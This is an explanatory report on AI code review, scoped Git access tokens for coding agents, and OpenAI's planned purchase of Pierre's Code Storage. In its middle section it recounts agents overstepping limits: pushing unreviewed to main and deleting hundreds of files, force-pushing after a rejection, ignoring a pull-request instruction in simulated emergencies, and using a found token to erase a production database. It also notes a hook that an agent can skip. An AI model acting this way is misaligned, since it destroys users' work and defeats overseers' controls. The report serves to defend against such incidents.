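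Switching to a model from another company may help less than one would hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance alone would give 33% on a question with four options. More accurate models shared more errors.

A repeat review by the same model does, however, differ considerably from the first. The same paper measured a 52.2% overlap between the findings of two such reviews. If each reported 10 problems, about 7 would appear in both and the second would add 3, some of which may be false alarms. Checking code is also often easier than writing it, since a reviewer needs to find only one input that makes the program fail, while the writer has to handle every input. OpenAI found that its reviewer could catch many known bugs with a small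 fraction of the computing time used to write the code. The blind spots therefore seem to be only partly shared, and a second review by any model is better than none.

Organizations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM that forbids it, while the Debian project's guidelines require a human review of every pull request. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a beta version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, in November.

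Meta lets a model approve some low-risk changes and sends the rest to a person. Its system first excludes sensitive code and estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. The model then reads the change and can approve it only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The system has merged over 331,000 changes this way, and teams reverted them a third as often as other changes. The lower rate shows that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely need a human reviewer, but not whether the model reviews as well as a person, because the system selects the safest changes.

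### A five-file fix from branch to merge

Suppose the bakery, which is in California, is closed on Mondays, but its website accepts Monday pickup orders. The programmer asks Codex to fix this. Codex works on its own branch, which in Code Storage could be an ephemeral one, and changes 64 lines in five files:

- `hours.json` now lists the closed days.
- `calendar.js` stops customers from choosing them.
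- `orders.py` rejects such orders on the server.
- `order.html` explains the rule.
- `test_orders.py` tests it.

The fix contains a bug. `orders.py` reads the pickup time in UTC, so a pickup at 6 p.m. on Sunday in California counts as Monday and the server rejects it. The new tests pass because they use only morning pickups.

| Step | What the tools speed up | What the programmer still has to judge |
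|---|---|---|
| Request | Codex finds the relevant code from a short description | Whether the description matches how the bakery works |
| Fix | Codex edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request | How much freedom to give the agent |
| Finding the changes | Trees marks the five files | Which unchanged files might matter too |
| Reading them | Diffs shows the 64 lines | Whether this is the right solution |
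| Automated review | Codex reports the time zone bug | Whether the report is correct and worth acting on |
| Correction | Codex repairs the bug, and Edit mode lets her reword the message in `order.html` herself | Whether the new version is better |
| Merge | Automated tests run again, and the host combines the branches | Whether the tests cover enough and the change can go live |

She can request the correction by writing `@codex fix it` under the report. OpenAI says this starts a new cloud task that updates the pull request. The whole process might take half an hour, most of which she spends reading. The repository's rules may also block the merge until she approves.

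The new code would also refuse every order for the Monday before Christmas, when the bakery is open and has its busiest day of the year. Neither the tests nor Codex's review would reveal this mistake. Codex did what the programmer asked, and a different model would have checked the code against the same request. She can find the mistake only if she knows the bakery opens that Monday or thinks to ask the owner.

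## What limits an agent's power to change or erase code?

Review protects a project only if an agent's changes have to wait for it. The developer blog of Karakun (2026), a software company, describes an incident in which changes reached `main` without review. A developer had asked Claude Code to write a script that cleaned up a settings file. Claude wrote a test for the script, but the test accidentally ran the script itself. The script cloned two repositories, wrote broken settings into them and pushed the result straight to both `main` branches.

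Claude then made things worse by trying to undo this in shallow clones that held only the latest commit. Git reverts a commit by comparing it with its parent. The parent was missing here, so Git treated the commit as if it had created every file in the project, and reverting it deleted them all. Claude committed and pushed the result without looking at the diff, removing 151 files from one repository and 723 from the other. One push also triggered an update of a live website, which stayed up only because the empty project failed to build. Claude later restored both repositories from full clones.

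A classifier had checked and allowed each of Claude's commands because reverting or pushing a commit is normal. A server can more simply check whether the sender has permission to change the branch at all.

### What a token allows

The signed token sent with every Code Storage request limits what an agent can change or erase. The customer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one to sign tokens, and registers the public one with Code Storage, which uses it to check the signatures. An agent gets a token but not the private key. It can read the token, but if it changed the expiry time, the signature would no longer match and Code Storage would reject the request.

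Suppose the bakery's app builder wants an agent to fix the order form on one branch within an hour. Decoded, the main part of the token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "app-builder",
  "sub": "order-form-agent",
  "repo": "bakery-site",
  "scopes": ["git:read", "git:write"],
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "refs": [
    ["refs/heads/agents/order-fix", ["no-force-push"]],
    ["*", ["no-push"]]
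  ]
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The app builder issued the token. Code Storage uses this name to find the builder's public keys. |
| `sub` | The agent's name, for the logs |
| `repo` | The one repository that the token opens |
| `scopes` | The agent may clone and fetch (`git:read`) and push (`git:write`). |
| `iat` | The time of issue in seconds since the start of 1970, here 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
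| `exp` | The expiry time, 3,600 seconds later |
| `refs` | The agent may write to `agents/order-fix`, but not force-push to it, and may not write anywhere else. |

A short header in front of this part names the signing method.

Two other scopes, `org:read` and `repo:write`, allow a token to list the customer's repositories and create new ones, respectively. According to Pierre Computer Company, no scope now includes another's permissions, so a token with only `git:write` can't clone a repository. In July 2026, Code Storage's *Authentication & Security* still described `git:write` as including read access, so programs written then may need an extra scope.

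### Branch protection inside the token

On GitHub, branch protection is a repository setting that covers everyone who pushes. Code Storage attaches its rules to tokens instead, so the builder can give its agent a token that can't change `main` and give its own server one that can. The disadvantage is that `main` is unprotected from any token that lacks the rule.

The `refs` field can hold three kinds of limit. `no-push` rejects every change to a branch, including creating or deleting it. `no-force-push` rejects pushes that would drop commits. `verify-sig` rejects commits without a valid signature. At first a token could only forbid forced pushes. *Granular Branch Protection* (Unknwon, 2026) announced rules for individual branches on 26 May, and signature checks followed in June.

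Code Storage applies the first rule that matches a branch and ignores the rest. If no rule matches, it allows the write. Without the last line in the example, the agent could therefore push to `main`. If that line came first, it would block everything, including the agent's own branch.

According to Code Storage's guide, `no-force-push` still allows deleting and creating branches. An agent could therefore presumably delete its branch and recreate it at a different commit, which would have the same effect as a force push. This hardly matters on a branch that only the agent uses, but `no-push` is the better rule for any branch the agent has no reason to change.

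A builder that sets none of these limits gives away far more. Besides lasting a year, the default token from `get_remote_url()` gives read and write access to every branch, and Code Storage's guide to Git commands lists `git push --force` among the things that write access allows. Code Storage's documentation still gave the one-year default in September 2026. By November it had renamed the call `remote_url`, and it now advises customers to use the shortest practical lifetime. Whichever version a builder uses, it is safest to set the limits explicitly. With the older Python names, this call gives the agent one branch for one hour:

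```python
url = await repo.get_remote_url(
    permissions=["git:read", "git:write"],
    ttl=3600,
    ref_policies=[
        {"pattern": "agents/order-fix", "ops": ["no-force-push"]},
        {"pattern": "*", "ops": ["no-push"]},
    ],
)
```

For an ephemeral branch, the first pattern must be the full stored name, which begins with `refs/namespaces/ephemeral/`. The rules limit only writing, so the agent can still read the whole repository.

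The short lifetime matters because anyone who copies a token can use it. Git saves a clone's address in a settings file, so a token in the address ends up on the sandbox's disk, where other programs can read it. Cloudflare recommends that users of its Git service send the token separately from the address when they work locally. If a Code Storage token leaks, the customer can cancel it by deleting the key that signed it, but that also cancels every other token signed with that key.

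A restricted key offers some protection against the builder's own mistakes. Its tokens can last at most an hour and can have only the scopes on the key's list. The key doesn't restrict branches, so the builder's program still has to add branch rules to each token.

### Would these limits have saved the two branches?

A token with `no-push` on `main` would have stopped both bad pushes in the Karakun incident, but `no-force-push` would not have stopped either. The commit that deleted 723 files was an ordinary commit on top of the previous one, and deleting files in a new commit doesn't remove them from Git's history. A one-hour limit on the token's lifetime wouldn't have helped unless the token had expired between the two pushes.

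Two weeks later, Claude amended a commit in another repository and tried to replace the old version on the server. Git rejected the push because the server's branch might have changed, and Claude immediately repeated it with plain `--force`. The second push overwrote only Claude's own earlier commit, so nothing was lost. Here `no-force-push` would have helped by rejecting the second push too.

The developer had left `main` unprotected to push small changes directly. Protecting it on the server would also have blocked the developer, because the agent was pushing with the developer's credentials. The post recommends a separate account for the agent in serious projects. Code Storage's tokens make that separation easy, as long as the agent can't find a person's token on the same machine.

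Written instructions are a weaker safeguard. The developer tested an instruction to use pull requests, and the agent followed it for a routine change. When told that production was down and the team was blocked, the agent pushed directly to `main` in 2 of 7 runs. Both pushes were correct fixes, and seven runs is a small sample, but a rule that an agent may break in an emergency can't be the main protection.

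The developer then added a pre-push hook, a program that Git runs before each push. The hook blocks the push if it detects that an agent started the command. In six more runs of the emergency, `main` was unchanged. But an agent can skip the hook with a single option, and the hook protects only the machine where it is installed.

### What Git history can and can't prove

A commit's ID can prove that nobody has altered the history behind it. Someone who wrote down the ID of the bakery's latest commit on Friday can check on Monday that it still leads to the same files and history. The ID doesn't prove who made the commit, because the builder's server could have supplied either the bakery owner's name or "Site agent".

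The IDs also don't prove that a branch is complete. Suppose `main` has three commits, and an agent makes a new one on top of the first and force-pushes it:

```text
Before:  A --- B --- C   (main)
After:   A --- D         (main)
```

Every ID in the new history is valid. Someone who clones the repository for the first time will see A and D, with no sign that B and C existed.

Git's `--force-with-lease` option should prevent this by refusing to overwrite a branch that has changed since the user's clone last recorded its state. But many code editors fetch in the background, which updates that record to include B and C even if nobody has merged them. The developer at Karakun tested this case, and the push discarded two commits. Adding `--force-if-includes` makes Git also check that the local branch has incorporated the fetched commits.

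Commits dropped by a force-push can often be recovered through the reflog of a clone that had them. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (jpaul.me, 2026) shows how to find the lost commit's ID in the reflog and create a branch there. In *Some things are never truly lost* (2026), Saidi describes accidentally force-pushing over a branch with two weeks of work. Saidi started to redo the work by hand, then asked Claude Code, which looked for the old commits in Git's local history. This method recovers only work that had been committed.

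An agent's reflog is lost when its sandbox shuts down, so a builder needs its own record. Code Storage's push webhook includes the commit IDs that the branch pointed to before and after the push. If the builder saves them, it can check whether the old commit is still part of the branch's history. If it isn't, someone has rewritten the branch, and the builder can try to create a new branch at the old commit. It should do so quickly, before Git deletes the dropped commits.

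Signatures give better evidence of who made a commit. Git signs the commit with the author's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this version. But the signature only identifies the key, so if an agent works on a programmer's laptop where Git signs every commit automatically, the agent's commits will carry the programmer's signature.

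Signatures can also become harder to check as people replace their keys or leave. GitHub used to check a signature each time someone requested it, so these changes could cause a commit to lose its "verified" mark. Since November 2024, GitHub has permanently stored the result and the time of the check (GitHub, *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview*, 2024).

With `verify-sig`, Code Storage checks the signature on every commit that a push adds to a branch against the customer's registered keys. Moving `main` from C back to A adds no commits, so the push can succeed without a signature check. Code Storage's signing guide therefore suggests combining `verify-sig` with `no-force-push`. `verify-sig` doesn't suit a builder that saves its edits with `create_commit`, as the bakery's does, because the branch would reject those unsigned commits.

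The server's logs are more useful to such a builder. The agent can choose any author name for its commits but can't change the `sub` field in its token. If each agent has its own `sub`, the builder can tell which agent's token was used for a push, but not whether somebody had copied the token. Pierre advertises detailed audit logs. According to Code Storage's *Branch Protection*, its storage logs also record the commit and the branch when a push fails the signature check.

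### When there is no history to restore

In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It is the best-known recent case of an agent deleting data, though it didn't involve Git. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request to the hosting provider, Railway, took nine seconds to erase both the database and the backups stored with it.

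The agent had found a long-lived token on disk, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on its web domains, but the token could also delete stored data. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

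Code Storage's tokens can't protect a database hosted elsewhere, but similar limits on scope and lifetime would have helped. A token that covered only domains couldn't have deleted the data, and one that lasted an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it.

Code Storage's `repo:write` scope similarly combines the power to create repositories with the power to delete them. The *Delete Repo* documentation lists it as the scope for deletion, although its name and the older documentation suggest that it is for creating repositories. A builder's server needs this scope to create repositories for new customers, but an agent that edits one website doesn't, and the default token leaves it out.

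Deleting a repository is also much harder to reverse than a bad push. Matthies (2025), in *Repo Delete Endpoint*, warns that deletion removes the data from hot and cold storage and that nobody can recover it. Pierre's newer documentation describes a "soft delete" followed by a cleanup, so Pierre may be able to recover a repository for a short time, but it doesn't promise to. Customers should keep a copy of any repository they can't risk losing in a place where their Code Storage keys can't delete it.

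Permissions on a server also don't protect files on the user's own computer. In July 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Будьте обрежені* (2026) reported that Codex, running GPT-5.6 with full access, had erased users' home folders on macOS and Linux. Codex's sandbox mode limits what the agent can change there, but those users had turned it off. Any commits they had pushed would have survived on the server, but unpushed commits would have been erased with the folder, along with the reflog.

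## What will the acquisition change for Codex, Pierre's customers and GitHub?

The acquisition has changed little so far, because OpenAI and Pierre remain separate companies until it closes. OpenAI has committed to letting customers continue using Code Storage after that, while it works to bring the product's features into Codex. It has also committed to keeping Pierre's open-source projects open source and contributing to them.

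| Subject | What OpenAI has said | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Code Storage | Customers can keep using it after closing while its features move into Codex | How long the separate service will last, and at what prices |
| Trees, Diffs and other open-source projects | They stay open source, and OpenAI will contribute | How many people will work on them |
| Codex | It will get Code Storage's features | Which features, and when |
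| The deal | It needs regulatory approvals and must meet other customary conditions | The price and the expected closing date |

The word "while" in the first commitment is ambiguous. It could mean that Code Storage will last only until Codex has the same features, or it could just describe two things that will happen at once. The promise about open source doesn't have this ambiguity, but it offers limited help to Code Storage's customers because the server they depend on doesn't seem to be one of the open-source projects.

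*OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on 5 November that the deal still needed approvals. Neither company seems to have announced an approval or a closing by early December, and OpenAI hasn't named the regulators involved. Pierre is small. It has raised about $24 million since its founding in 2023, according to *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* (吕, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A regulator with doubts about the deal would probably worry more about OpenAI buying a supplier to its competitors than about Pierre's size.

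吕 also reports that Codex already includes Code Storage, but OpenAI says this only of Trees and Diffs.

### What Codex might gain

OpenAI describes its plans in broad terms. It wants to cover software development from an agent's first branch to release, and to connect the code that companies release with their employees' decisions. More specific predictions are guesses, though some are more likely than others.

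The most likely addition is a repository that Codex hosts itself. A cloud task today usually starts from a repository on GitHub, which suits programmers but not the many newer Codex users who have never needed a GitHub account. If the bakery owner asked Codex for a website instead of using an app builder, Codex could create a repository for her, save every version there and restore last week's opening hours on request, without her having to know what a commit is.

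Codex already has a plugin called Sites that builds and publishes websites with a database and file storage. Users can save a version of a site for review before publishing it. Code Storage could keep the history of those versions, but OpenAI hasn't announced an integration between the two.

Codex could also use Code Storage to save agents' sessions, as Pierre recommends to its customers. This would fit with OpenAI's acquisition of Ona, formerly Gitpod, which it agreed to in June 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Ona to run Codex agents inside the customer’s own cloud*. Ona supplies cloud environments that keep running when users close their laptops, and OpenAI wants them for tasks that take hours or days. That deal was also subject to regulatory approval.

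An Ona environment is the computer an agent works on. Code Storage would keep a copy of the work elsewhere, so Codex could resume a three-day task even if the environment failed on the second day.

But the two products may suit different customers. Ona's users include the oldest bank in the United States and one of Europe's largest drug companies, and it can run agents inside a cloud that the customer controls. A bank that wants this for security reasons is unlikely to let Codex copy every session to a shared service outside its cloud. OpenAI would have to offer a version of Code Storage that runs in the bank's cloud, or save the sessions to whatever Git host the bank already has.

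### Could OpenAI combine Code Storage with Pando?

吕 sees Pando and Code Storage as complementary, with Pando handling large numbers of writes and Pierre adding storage and review. OpenAI's announcement mentions Pando as an example of how the systems around Git have to change, but OpenAI hasn't said it will combine Pando with Code Storage.

Codex could put a new website in Code Storage and a large company's monorepo on a server like Pando. Both accept ordinary Git commands, so the user would see no difference.

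Putting Code Storage's programming interface on top of Pando's storage would let OpenAI run one system instead of two, but it would take more work. Some safeguards would carry over easily. For example, the `expected_head_sha` check, which stops one agent from overwriting another's commit, involves a single branch, and Pando already accepts only one of two competing updates to a branch.

Calls that involve two branches would need more care. For example, an app builder might promote the ephemeral branch `fix/2` under the name `order-fix` and then delete `fix/2`. A reader that sees the updates in that order will always find at least one of the two names. But Pando guarantees order only within each branch, so a reader might see the deletion first and briefly find neither. A program that treats this as lost work might start the whole task again. OpenAI could avoid the problem by making both changes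 in one database transaction, but it would have to find every call with this weakness.

Pando has also had only one customer, OpenAI. A public service has to keep customers' repositories apart, issue tokens, measure usage and send bills. Pierre has built all of that and run it under heavy traffic, so its team's experience may be more useful to OpenAI than Pierre's storage system.

### Customers that compete with Codex

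Amp is a coding agent like Codex, and Sites competes with Lovable and Bolt for people who want an app without writing code. Once the deal closes, Amp, Lovable and Bolt will be buying storage from a competitor.

Lovable probably has the most at stake, since all its production traffic goes through Code Storage. Thornton quotes Will Rudenmalm, a Lovable engineer, who calls Pierre "foundational infrastructure" for the company's work. Engineers from Pierre and Lovable also designed parts of the system together, so Pierre's staff know a good deal about how Lovable operates and how fast it is growing. Pierre hasn't published similar details about Bolt or Amp. None of the three customers seems to have commented publicly on the acquisition.

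Moving a single repository to another host is easy, because Code Storage uses standard Git:

```bash
git clone --mirror https://t:JWT@app-builder.code.storage/bakery-site.git
cd bakery-site.git
git push --mirror https://new-host.example/bakery-site.git
```

With `--mirror`, Git copies every ref the server lists, including branches and notes. The commits keep their IDs, so any IDs in the app builder's database still work. The builder would presumably have to copy ephemeral branches separately, through those branches' own address, and large files through Git LFS.

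Lovable would have to do this on a much larger scale. At 8 million new repositories a week, it creates 416 million a year. If it could copy 250 a second, its peak rate for creating them, copying a year's worth would take 19 days. At 1 megabyte each, the downloads would cost about $62,000 at list prices. Most of the repositories would be in cold storage, and if each one were billed at the hot price for a week after thawing, that would add about $350,000. Lovable could avoid most of that addition by deleting each repository from Code Storage as soon as it had checked the copy.

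Lovable could also move gradually, by creating new projects on the new host and copying an old one only when its user next opens it. Most of the abandoned projects would then never need to move, but Lovable would have to either delete them or keep paying Pierre to store them.

The programs around the repositories would be harder to replace. Cloudflare's Artifacts offers similar calls, but Lovable would still have to rewrite its own code to use them. Moving to GitHub would require more changes. In the online discussion mentioned earlier, Thornton counted about 15 requests to save a ten-file change through one of GitHub's APIs: one to look up the latest commit, one to create a branch, ten to upload the files, and one each to make the tree, make the commit and move the branch. Code Storage needs one request. A programmer can put all 15 in a single function, but they would still count toward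 GitHub's rate limits, which Pierre Computer Company promised its customers they could avoid.

Access control also needs slow, careful work, because another host will have different token rules and a mistake could let one user read another's code. Finally, the new host would need to handle Lovable's peaks, and few hosts are likely to have tested at 250 new repositories a second.

A company the size of Lovable could therefore probably leave within months, but not within days. A customer can prepare by also sending each new commit to a second host, which Code Storage's webhooks make fairly simple.

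### What OpenAI could see

After the acquisition closes, OpenAI, a competitor of Lovable, will own the company that holds the code written by Lovable's users, as well as records of how many projects they create and how often they change them. Those records would be useful to a team that builds a competing product. OpenAI's announcement doesn't commit to keeping the records from the people who work on Codex.

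Encryption wouldn't solve this for most customers. If Lovable encrypted its files before saving them, Code Storage could no longer search them, show useful diffs or merge two people's edits, so Lovable would be paying for features it couldn't use. Existing contracts may restrict how Pierre can use customers' data, but customers will have to check whether those limits would still apply under a new owner.

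OpenAI has some reason to treat these customers well, because they can leave and other companies that might rely on its services will notice how it behaves. Many technology companies also buy from their competitors without trouble. OpenAI kept code on GitHub, and it reportedly started looking for a replacement because of outages, not because Microsoft had misused its access.

The revenue is a weaker reason. In the earlier example, a company with as many repositories as Lovable paid about $350,000 a year for their first week of storage. Even ten times as much would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. If OpenAI later decides that a separate service distracts Pierre's engineers from Codex, the lost sales are unlikely to change its mind.

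Ona promised to support customers under its existing commitments until its own deal closed, and said its team would then join Codex. Pierre's customers have a better promise because it extends past closing, although nobody has said by how much.

### Is OpenAI building a rival to GitHub?

Deutscher reports that some observers saw the acquisition as a move against GitHub. Eight months earlier, on 3 March 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Is Developing an Alternative to Microsoft’s GitHub* cited a person with knowledge of the project and said GitHub's outages had prompted it. Reuters' *OpenAI is Developing Alternative To Microsoft's GitHub* (2026) relayed the story the next day, including that employees had considered selling the product to OpenAI's customers. Reuters could not verify the report, and none of the three companies immediately responded to its questions.

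The project may well have been Pando. OpenAI was building Pando at the time, and The Information called the alternative "internal" in its headline. The source expected the project to take months, and Pando was in use by April. But Codex agents wrote most of Pando, so it could easily have been finished sooner than an outsider expected. Or the source may have been describing a larger project that included pages for people to review and discuss code, with Pando as only the first part.

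The larger plan would return Pierre's founders to their original goal of competing with GitHub, and OpenAI could give them the money and users they lacked. OpenAI already has an agent that writes code, a reviewer that checks it, libraries that display the changes, and a way to publish websites. To match GitHub, it would still need places to report bugs and discuss changes, automated builds that work with other companies' tools, and the large collection of public projects that brings programmers to GitHub.

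The other reading is that OpenAI is simply filling gaps in Codex. Earlier in 2026 it agreed to buy Astral, which makes widely used open-source Python tools, and promised to support those tools after the deal closed, much as it has with Pierre's. It said then that it wanted Codex to take part in the whole development process, not just generate code. Astral supplies tools for checking and installing Python code, Ona supplies the environments, and Pierre would supply storage and better ways to read changes. According to 吕, Cat Wu, who had led product work on Anthropic's Claude Code, announced a move to OpenAI on the same day as the Pierre announcement.

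This narrower reading fits OpenAI's statements better. The company has not announced a competitor to GitHub and says it wants to build on the Git workflows developers already use. It also has a practical reason to stay on good terms with GitHub, because many Codex customers keep their code there and Codex opens and reviews pull requests there. A company with years of discussions, access rules and automated builds on GitHub won't move them just because Codex offers a repository.

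But OpenAI could take business from GitHub without building a copy of it. GitHub gained 20 million new repositories a month in the spring of 2026. If 5 million Codex users each started one project a month in a repository hosted by OpenAI, OpenAI would gain a quarter as many. Some of those projects would otherwise have started on GitHub, but many would not exist at all, because their creators wouldn't have written software without an agent. GitHub would therefore lose more of its future growth than of its current business.

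### Microsoft on both sides

Microsoft owns GitHub and about 27% of OpenAI, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), which draws on a filing for the quarter that ended in March. If a dollar of value moved from GitHub to OpenAI, Microsoft would get back about 27 cents through its stake. It would still lose money overall, but less than if the dollar moved to Cursor or Cloudflare.

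Microsoft also earns money as a supplier to OpenAI. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's accounts for the 2026 fiscal year, puts the company's revenue from commercial agreements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion. OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI stored its users' repositories on Azure, it would be paying Microsoft to host a competitor to GitHub. But OpenAI could store them on Amazon's cloud instead, which a change to its agreement with Microsoft in April allowed it to use.

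Microsoft could respond by making GitHub harder for Codex to use, for instance with tighter limits on clones and automated pull requests. Some of Pierre's first customers feared similar limits on their own products. This would be risky for Microsoft, because GitHub's own paying customers would lose a useful tool, and Cursor already offers them another place to keep their code.
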